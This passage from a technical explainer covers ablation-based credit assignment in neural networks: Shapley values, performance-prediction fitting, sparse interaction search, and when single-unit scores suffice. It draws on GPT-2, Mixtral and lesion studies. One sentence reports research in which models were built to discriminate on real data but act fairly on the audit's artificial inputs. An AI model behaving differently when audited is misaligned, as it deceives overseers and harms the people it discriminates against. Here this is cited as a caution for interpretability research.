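Shares also depend on how the researcher divides the network, so G's value differs across the following three cases even though G does the same thing in each. If A and B count as one unit, G and the combined worker are both necessary, and each has a value of 1/2. Splitting the worker into two raises G's value to 2/3. With nine interchangeable workers, G's value is 0.9 and each worker's is about 0.01.

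Kumar and colleagues point out that adding a copy of one input variable to a model changes the credit of the others, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In a transformer, the units could be layers, heads or neurons. A researcher who chooses the smallest units may give a gate more credit merely because the parts of its workers are counted separately. Repeating the analysis with suspected substitutes grouped together would show how much the choice of units affects the credit.

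The replacement value also matters. Suppose the network has a fourth unit, C, whose output is always 1, and the network fails if this output changes to 0. Suppose also that zero and mean ablation give the same results for G, A and B.

| Ablation of C | C | G | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Zero | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

Under mean ablation, C keeps its normal output, so ablating it has no effect. Under zero ablation, C is as necessary as G and receives part of the credit that otherwise goes to the other units. The single losses of G, A and B are 1, 0 and 0 under both methods. A unit's single loss depends only on its own replacement value, whereas its Shapley value also depends on the replacement values for all the other units.

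Ablating many units at once can also put the network into states it never normally reaches. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose third input is always the product of the first two. Replacing only the third input breaks this rule, so the model receives a kind of example that was absent from its training data. They also cite work in which researchers built models that discriminated illegally on real data but behaved differently on the artificial examples used to calculate Shapley values, which made the models appear fair.

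No replacement value removes this dependence. One way to handle it is to choose a value with a clear meaning, as *Circuit Fingerprints* does with the corrupted prompt. The shares then account for the difference between two specific prompts, not for performance in general. Another way is to repeat the calculation with a second replacement value and check which conclusions still hold. Small measurement errors seem to matter less. Zavaglia and Hilgetag found that their values for the cat brain were sensitive to categorical changes in the data but not to gradual ones.

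Verdinelli and Wasserman show that Shapley values can give substantial credit to an input variable that doesn't influence the outcome, merely because it is correlated with variables that do. This happens when the payoff measures what can be predicted from a set of variables. The objection doesn't apply to ablation, because the payoff is then what the network does when a unit's output changes. A unit whose output makes no difference in any combination has a value of 0, however closely its activity follows that of other units.

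### Matching the number to the decision

An engineer who wants to delete one unit and leave the rest alone needs that unit's single loss. To delete several units, the engineer needs their joint loss. In the compact yeast function, deleting *REV3* and *RAD24* together causes a loss of 0.88. Their single losses add up to 1.08 and their Shapley values to 0.43, so neither sum predicts the joint loss.

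Shapley values are appropriate when the shares have to add up to the whole, for example when comparing how evenly a network spreads different tasks over the same units. They are also useful for screening, because they can reveal units whose contribution is hidden because another unit can substitute for them. Much of their appeal comes from the four properties, but *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* points out that these don't strictly hold for approximate values, which most studies use. Estimating the values by adding units in randomly chosen orders keeps the total correct, because the gains in each order add up to it, but two interchangeable units may get different values by chance.

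A researcher needs the scores of the individual combinations to claim that a unit is a gate, a worker, a backup or a suppressor, because the averages can't distinguish these roles. A full table of combinations has 8 rows for three units, but would have 524,288 for the 19 neurons of the Space Invaders network and about 2 quadrillion for the 51 connections.

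## Which combinations to test when there are too many

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triplets and 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³. Suppose a computer can run the model on 1,000 prompts a second, and each loss is averaged over 1,000 prompts, so that each combination takes one second to test. Ablating every pair would take about three hours, every triplet nearly six days, and every subset about 7 × 10³⁵ years.

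| Units | Pairs | Triplets | Subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads of the IOI circuit | 325 | 2,600 | 67 million |
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 487,344 | 2 × 10⁴³ |
| 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B | 32,640 | 2,763,520 | 1 × 10⁷⁷ |

Researchers reduce the number of combinations they test by fitting a predictor to a sample of multi-unit ablations, adding units in random orders, or testing only groups of units they suspect share a role.

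### Fitting a predictor to a sample of ablations

Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin (2000), in *Who Does What?*, introduced the Performance Prediction Algorithm (PPA). It gives each unit a single number, c(i), called its contribution. To predict how a damaged network will perform, it adds the contributions of the intact units and passes the sum through a curve f:

predicted performance = f(sum of c(i) over the intact units).

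Performance is expressed as a fraction of the intact network's score, and the sizes of the contributions add up to 1. For every combination, the same curve relates performance to the summed contributions of the units left intact, and it never falls as that sum rises. Because the curve can bend, the loss from ablating several units together doesn't have to equal the sum of their separate losses. For example, if the curve is flat near the top, the first few ablations reduce performance only slightly.

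The algorithm has to find both the contributions and the curve, so it improves them in turn:

1. Ablate units in a sample of combinations and record the performance of each.
2. Give every unit a random starting contribution.
3. Hold the contributions fixed and fit the curve. Isotonic regression finds the non-falling sequence of values closest to the measured performances, and a second step smooths it.
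4. Hold the curve fixed and adjust the contributions to reduce the squared prediction error. Rescale them so that their sizes add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error stops falling or the algorithm reaches a set number of rounds.

One sum and one curve are enough to represent the G–A–B network. If G contributes 0.5 and each worker contributes 0.25, the three combinations that work have sums of 1, 0.75 and 0.75, and the five that fail have sums of 0.5 or less. A curve that rises from 0 to 1 between 0.5 and 0.75 predicts all eight results exactly, without any pair or triplet terms.

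However, contributions of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 predict the results equally well with a curve that rises between 0.8 and 0.9. So contributions that predict accurately may not be the only correct way to divide the credit.

### A network built to mislead

Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested the algorithm on a ten-neuron network that they designed to contain redundancy, feedback and modulation. Neurons 1 to 6 are active by default. When neurons 2 and 3 are both on, they modulate neuron 8, changing how it responds to its input. Performance is the activity of neuron 10, which also feeds back into the network.

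| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlating each neuron's activity with performance | Gives neuron 9 a high contribution, although it doesn't affect performance |
| Ablating one neuron at a time | Misses neurons 4, 5 and 6, which are involved in redundant interactions |
| PPA | Identifies every neuron that matters, including the slight effect of feedback from neuron 10 |

Each of the ten neurons can be intact or ablated, which gives 1,024 combinations. The algorithm used 64 of them. Some had little damage, with each neuron having at most a 20% chance of being ablated, and the others had severe damage, with a chance above 90%. The fit settled after ten rounds.

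Aharonov-Barki and colleagues then predicted the performance of 230 test combinations with any degree of damage. Predicted and actual performance correlated at 0.9978, with a mean error of 0.0007. If this is a mean squared error, like the one the algorithm minimises, the typical error is about 0.026, or 2.6% of intact performance. The error is more informative than the correlation here, because when a test set ranges from nearly intact to nearly destroyed networks, a predictor can achieve a fairly high correlation just by telling light damage from heavy.

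The algorithm also worked on three of the evolved foraging agents, with correlations of 0.9999, 0.9922 and 0.9967 on 100 test combinations each. The command neuron contributed heavily in all three. The motor neurons contributed almost nothing in the agent with a position sensor, but they mattered in the other two, whose memory relied on feedback from those neurons. These results match earlier findings about the agents from clamping and other tests.

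Aharonov-Barki and colleagues also used the contributions to calculate how localised each agent's task was. Their index is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by its largest possible value, so it is 0 if every neuron contributes equally and 1 if a single neuron does everything. The agent with a position sensor scored 0.56 and the other two scored 0.35 and 0.47. Different sets of contributions can sometimes predict equally well, so an index like this is safer to interpret if repeated fits from different starting values agree.

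*Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, a later paper by Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), describes a related method called functional contribution analysis. In evolved agents, it predicted the results of multiple lesions significantly better than the single-lesion approach did. The paper also applies the method to individual connections to find the part of the network that contributes most to performance.

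### When one sum is not enough

Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, reported that contributions from single units couldn't accurately describe more complex evolved controllers. Precise predictions also required contributions from certain conjunctions, meaning combinations of units that matter together. Ruppin concluded that describing a task as divided among separate brain regions is a gross oversimplification. He gave no error figures for the complex controllers, so it is unclear how much the conjunctions improved the predictions.

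A single sum can fail, for example, in a network of four units that works only if A and B are both intact or C and D are both intact. For the prediction to be correct, the sums A + B and C + D must lie above the point where the curve rises, and A + C and B + D must lie below it. No choice of contributions and curve can do this, because both pairs of sums add up to the same total, A + B + C + D.

A single sum also fails when a unit helps in some networks and harms others. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, the suppressor that begins to help once the name movers are gone, is such a unit. The sum gives each unit a contribution with a fixed sign, so adding the unit can't raise the predicted performance in one network and lower it in another.

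The remedy is to give a combination its own contribution, which is added to the sum only when all its members are intact. In the four-unit example, the pairs A–B and C–D can each contribute 1/2, while the single units contribute nothing. A curve that rises from 0 at a sum of 0 to 1 at a sum of 1/2 then predicts every case. The same research group continued this work in Segev, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues (2003), *High-Dimensional Analysis of Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*.

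Adding a contribution for every pair raises the number of unknowns for GPT-2 small from 144 to 10,440. The researcher therefore needs either many more ablations or a way to find the few combinations that matter.

### Recovering a few strong interactions

Recent methods assume that the interactions are sparse, meaning that most are zero or negligible. If they are, a researcher can ablate random sets of units and search for a few terms that explain the results, using fewer runs than there are possible terms.

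The search can find only the kinds of term it includes. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) proves that tests of one unit at a time can't detect a pair interaction between two units whose separate effects are zero. In the G–A–B network, for example, ablating A alone or B alone would give 0 however precisely the effect was measured. The paper adds a term for each product of two units' states, which is the smallest extension that can represent a pair interaction.

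The sampled combinations also have to distinguish between these terms. Suppose a researcher ablates A, B and C separately, and then all three together. The first three runs give the single losses. The A–B, A–C and B–C interactions appear only in the fourth run, so any of them could explain an unexpected joint loss. *Mechanistic Tomography* states formally that a set of measurements that reliably recovers single effects doesn't necessarily recover pair interactions.

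*SPEX* (2025) looks for sparse interactions among the parts of a language model's input by masking different combinations of them. The same calculation works for ablated units. It represents performance with Fourier terms, one for every subset S of the units:

F(S) = average over all combinations of [performance × (−1)^(number of units in S that are off)].

SPEX estimates the large terms without measuring every combination. It uses the Fourier representation partly because noise affects it less than it affects interactions calculated by adding and subtracting losses. A triplet interaction combines eight measurements. If each has an independent random error of size σ, the triplet's error is √8 σ, or about 2.8σ. The Fourier term for three units averages the same eight measurements, so its error is about 0.35σ. For ten units, the errors are 32σ and about 0.03σ. Researchers can still calculate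 ordinary interactions from the fitted model.

Whether interactions are sparse depends partly on how the researcher represents them. For G–A–B, only three of the terms counted from the intact network are nonzero, but all eight Fourier terms are nonzero. The constant and the G term are both 3/8, and the other six are 1/8 or −1/8. A search that finds no sparse solution in one representation may therefore find one in another.

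*ProxySPEX* (2025) reduces the number of runs further by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that when many units interact strongly, some of those units also interact in smaller groups. It fits a set of decision trees to the sampled results, then searches the trees for interactions instead of running the model again. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), this is about as faithful as SPEX with a tenth of the model runs. *ProxySPEX* also applies the method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with attention heads as the units to mask.

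The assumption of a hierarchy can fail, for example when the output depends only on whether an odd number of three units are on. The only nonzero Fourier terms are then the constant and the one for all three units, so the single and pair terms can't be used to find the triplet.

Finding an interaction doesn't explain it. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* reports that complex logical combinations of words are hard for researchers to interpret. It evaluated the combinations against a plain list of words that people had marked as relevant, which didn't show how the words should combine. A recovered triplet of units is a reason to run all eight combinations of the three, which can show whether one of them is a gate or a backup.

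### Adding units in random orders

Estimating Shapley values from random orderings of the units requires no assumption about which interactions are strong. Dixit and colleagues did this for the 256 experts of Mixtral-8x7B, which has eight experts in each of 32 layers and uses two per layer for each token.

Dixit and colleagues sampled 1,000 orders. Each order produces 256 partly or fully restored networks, so the calculation covers up to 256,000. They scored performance on nine tasks: addition, subtraction, multiplication, recognising each of five languages, and naming capital cities. To save time, they reduced the model's weights to 4-bit precision, but the calculation still took just under nine days on one A100 graphics processor.

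That is about 3 seconds per network. At this speed, ablating every expert alone would take about 13 minutes, and ablating every pair would take about 27 hours. Sampling orders therefore takes much less time than testing every subset, but not necessarily less than testing every pair.

One expert in the first layer had by far the highest contribution there. Removing it lowered the average accuracy, normally 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven experts made no significant difference. Dixit and colleagues then removed experts according to their contributions to arithmetic and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which it normally scores about 65%.

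| Experts removed | Result on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| Lowest contributor | Accuracy rises slightly |
| 5 lowest contributors | Accuracy falls by 4% on average |
| 70 lowest contributors | Accuracy falls by 14% |
| One high contributor | Accuracy falls about as much as with the 70 lowest removed |
| 40 highest contributors | Accuracy falls to zero |

These joint removals support the ranking, particularly because GSM8K wasn't one of the tasks used to calculate it. They are weaker evidence of the size of each contribution, because they don't compare a predicted loss with the measured one.

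### How precise a sampled value is

Averaging over random orders gives an unbiased estimate, but with a random error. If a unit's gain has a standard deviation of s between orders, the standard error after p orders is

s / √p.

In the G–A–B network, worker A gains 1 in a sixth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so s is 0.37. After 1,000 orders the standard error is 0.012, which is small compared with A's value of 0.167.

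With 256 units, the average value is much smaller. Suppose that in each order a single expert, equally likely to be any of the 256, supplied all of Mixtral's accuracy of 0.878. Each expert would then have a value of 0.0034, with a standard error of 0.0017 after 1,000 orders. The error is smaller if several experts share the gain in each order. Even so, 1,000 orders can identify a dominant expert much more reliably than they can rank the many experts with small contributions. A sampled ranking is therefore most useful with the standard error beside each value.

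Researchers also learn little about the nearly intact network from random orders, because most of the networks they test have many heads missing. They directly measure the loss from ablating two particular heads of GPT-2 small only when those heads come last, which happens in one order out of 10,296. A sample of 1,000 orders would test at most about 10% of the pairs this way.

Dixit and colleagues leave the analysis of pairs to future work.

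### Testing groups with a suspected common role

Researchers who already know something about the units can treat a group of them as one unit. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have 67 million combinations, but its seven groups have only 128, including 21 pairs and 35 triplets.

Treating the three name movers as one group and the eight backups as another gives one number for their interaction. It covers all 24 pairs of a name mover and a backup, along with every larger combination that includes members of both groups. The number doesn't show which heads are responsible, and positive and negative interactions within it may cancel.

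Grouping units by known role also limits the search to what researchers already suspect, and leaves out units with no known role, such as the unlabelled features in the single-cell model. Researchers can find unlabelled candidates with methods, such as Conditional Co-Ablation, that rank units by how their effects change after an ablation.

Another way to narrow the search is to remove all the apparently unimportant units at once. Dixit and colleagues did this in networks with 200 hidden neurons that classify handwritten digits. In networks trained with a penalty on large connection weights, removing the 160 neurons with the lowest Shapley values didn't reduce performance, but removing the other 40 reduced accuracy to chance. A search for interactions could then concentrate on those 40, which form 780 pairs, compared with 19,900 for all 200.

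In networks trained without the penalty, accuracy was still 50% after the top 40 neurons were removed. The remaining 160 could therefore perform a substantial part of the task, and it would be a mistake to leave them out of the search. This check is useful because it removes neurons jointly. Removing the 160 one at a time could have shown no loss even if they were backups for one another.

Splitting a large group in half to locate an interaction has a similar risk. If A and B are redundant and fall into different halves, ablating either half alone causes no loss. Each half therefore needs to be tested both with the other half intact and with it ablated. Comparing the suspected group with random groups of the same size, at similar depths and with similar losses from ablating each unit alone, shows whether it interacts more than an arbitrary group.

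### When single-unit scores are enough

If the losses from ablating units one at a time add up to nearly the joint loss, adding pair terms improves the prediction very little. This is true of the three name movers. The sum predicts the joint loss poorly only when a researcher ablates the backups too.

Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, tested whether pair interactions would improve their ranking of individual neurons in two language models. They measured performance as the difference in average logits between two sets of opening words, such as those that begin a refusal and those that begin a compliant answer. They ablated pairs of highly ranked neurons in different layers and subtracted the effects of ablating each neuron alone from the joint effect.

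| Model | Neurons considered | Pairs tested | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Top 30 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | Top 20 | 43 | 0.18 |

Across 16 prompts, the sum of the pair interactions correlated weakly with the shortfall in the single-neuron effects in both models. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that the interactions are noisy and don't add up to a coherent correction. They continue to rank the neurons by their separate scores.

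This supports using single scores for a first ranking of those neurons, but it doesn't show that the interactions are zero. With only 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. Large positive and negative interactions could also cancel in the sum. The test covers only neurons that ranked highly, so it would miss a backup neuron whose own score is low. Liu and colleagues accept that pair tests can't rule out interactions in circuits where each neuron's effect is too small to measure.

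Whether effects seem to add also depends on the performance measure, as a study of sycophancy shows. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, prompted Gemma-2-9B-it to be agreeable out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. They ablated heads alone and together, and used KL divergence to measure how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. The pairs in the table are from the warmth condition.

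| Heads ablated | Joint effect divided by the sum of single effects |
|---|---|
| 22.9 and 22.3 | 1.74 |
| 26.6 and 22.9 | 1.51 |
| 26.6 and 22.3 | 1.43 |
| 22.9 and 18.5 | 0.28 |
| 22.10 and 22.11 | 0.24 |
| 22.3 and 18.5 | 0.16 |
| Top 6 heads, in the three conditions | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Top 10 heads, in the three conditions | 0.96 to 1.48 |

Jain and colleagues call two heads redundant when the ratio of their joint effect to the sum of their single effects is below 1, and suggest that the heads compensate for one another. But if the heads were backups for each other, the ratio would be above 1. A ratio below 1 would normally suggest serial dependence, but that doesn't fit well either, because in the three pairs with low ratios the joint effect is less than half of the sum and therefore smaller than the larger single effect. In these pairs, ablating the head with the smaller effect partly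 reversed the effect of ablating the other.

All six pairs have a simpler explanation. Small KL divergences grow with the square of the change in the logits. If two heads each push the logits by 1 in the same direction, the joint effect is proportional to 2² = 4, while the single effects add up to 1 + 1 = 2, a ratio of 2. If they push in opposite directions, the joint effect and the ratio are 0. Heads whose effects on the logits add perfectly can therefore produce any ratio between 0 and 2. Measuring a signed change, such as a logit difference, would show whether these heads interact.

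In the warmth condition, the ratio for the top ten heads together was 0.96, or nearly additive, but the ratios for pairs ranged from 0.16 to 1.74. Errors in the single scores may cancel in a large set, so an accurate total for that set doesn't show that single scores predict smaller sets equally well.

### When the data cause the error

Single-region methods can also fail for a reason unrelated to interactions. Zavaglia, Malherbe and colleagues (2024), in *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches*, used the real lesions of 581 stroke patients, divided among 41 brain regions. They invented brain functions that depended on one or two regions, calculated how each patient would perform, and tested whether four methods could identify those regions.

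Lesion Symptom Correlation relates the damage in each region to performance. Lesion Symptom Mapping compares patients with and without damage to a region. The other two methods consider all regions together. Multi-Area Pattern Prediction measures how much worse a predictor becomes without information about one region, and the Shapley method uses a predictor to fill in missing combinations. The table gives the percentage of regions that each method correctly classified as involved or not involved.

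| How the function depends on the regions | Symptom correlation | Symptom mapping | Pattern prediction | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One region, intact or damaged | 33 | 48 | 100 | 100 |
| Both of two regions needed | 22 | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Either of two regions enough | 39 | 47 | 98 | 93 |
| Average of two partly damaged regions | 19 | 33 | 52 | 64 |

In the first row, only one region matters, so there is no interaction, but both single-region methods still perform badly. Strokes tend to damage neighbouring regions together because those regions share a blood supply. A region that does nothing can then seem important because patients usually lose it along with one that matters. Correcting for total lesion size raised the accuracy of symptom mapping from 48% to 71%, still well below the other methods.

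The last row contains no interaction either. Performance is the average of how intact the two regions are, so their losses add, although Zavaglia and colleagues call this case redundant. The comparison is good evidence for analysing natural lesions jointly, but it doesn't isolate the harm done by ignoring interactions.

Researchers who ablate an artificial network can avoid this problem by deciding independently whether to ablate each unit. The problem can return if they always ablate certain heads together, for example by removing whole layers. A predictor then can't separate the effects of those heads.

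A single measure of accuracy can also hide a serious error. Zavaglia and colleagues tested a case where either of two regions was enough, with 10% noise added. Pattern prediction classified 100% of the regions correctly by their threshold, but they put its error in assigning contributions at 95%. The Shapley method classified 98% correctly, with an error of 23%. A check should therefore compare the predicted values as well as the list of units a method selects.

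### Deciding when to stop

The most direct check is to predict joint losses that played no part in fitting the model, then measure them. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Set the range.** Decide how many units the conclusion will cover ablating together, and how large an error is acceptable.
2. **Reserve test sets.** Choose random combinations of several sizes, along with groups suspected of interacting, before fitting anything.
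3. **Predict from single losses.** Add the losses of the units in each test set and compare the total with the measured joint loss.
4. **Add pair interactions.** Keep them only if they reduce the error on the test sets by more than the results vary between samples of prompts.
5. **Repeat with triplets.** Stop when another order brings no such improvement or when the error is already acceptable.

With pairs included, the predicted loss for a set of units is

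sum of L(i) + sum of I(ij),

where the second sum covers every pair in the set. A suitable measure of error is the average squared difference between predicted and measured losses. It is also worth calculating this separately for each size of set, because an average over all sizes could hide a failure in the largest ones.

The size of the tested sets determines which interactions they can reveal. For example, redundancy among three interchangeable workers shows up only in a set that contains all three. The table gives the chance that a random set of heads from GPT-2 small contains a particular pair or triplet.

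| Heads ablated | Contains a given pair | Contains a given triplet |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 144 | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| 72 of 144 | 25% | 12% |

Having a 95% chance of including a given triplet at least once takes about 4,000 random sets of 14 heads, but only 23 sets of 72. However, ablating 72 heads, half of the total, may reduce performance so much that losing one more function makes no difference. Random sets therefore work best alongside smaller sets chosen for a reason, such as a shared role or a large gap between noising and denoising scores.

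The rule can also end testing too early. In the G–A–B network, the single losses correctly predict a loss of 1 when all three units are ablated. Adding the pair interactions changes the prediction to 2, so someone who checked only that set would reject the pair interactions and miss the redundancy between A and B. Ablating only A and B reveals the redundancy, because the single losses predict 0 and the measured loss is 1. When pair interactions are large but don't improve the predictions for bigger sets, triplets containing those pairs are worth testing before stopping.

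A report needs to state how many combinations were possible at each order, how many the researcher tested and how the researcher chose them. It also needs to give the prompts, the performance measure, the replacement value and the sizes of the test sets. For GPT-2 small, such a statement might read: "We ablated all 144 heads singly, 300 of the 10,296 pairs (chosen by role) and 200 random sets of 5 to 20 heads. We did not test triplets separately or ablate more than 20 heads at once."
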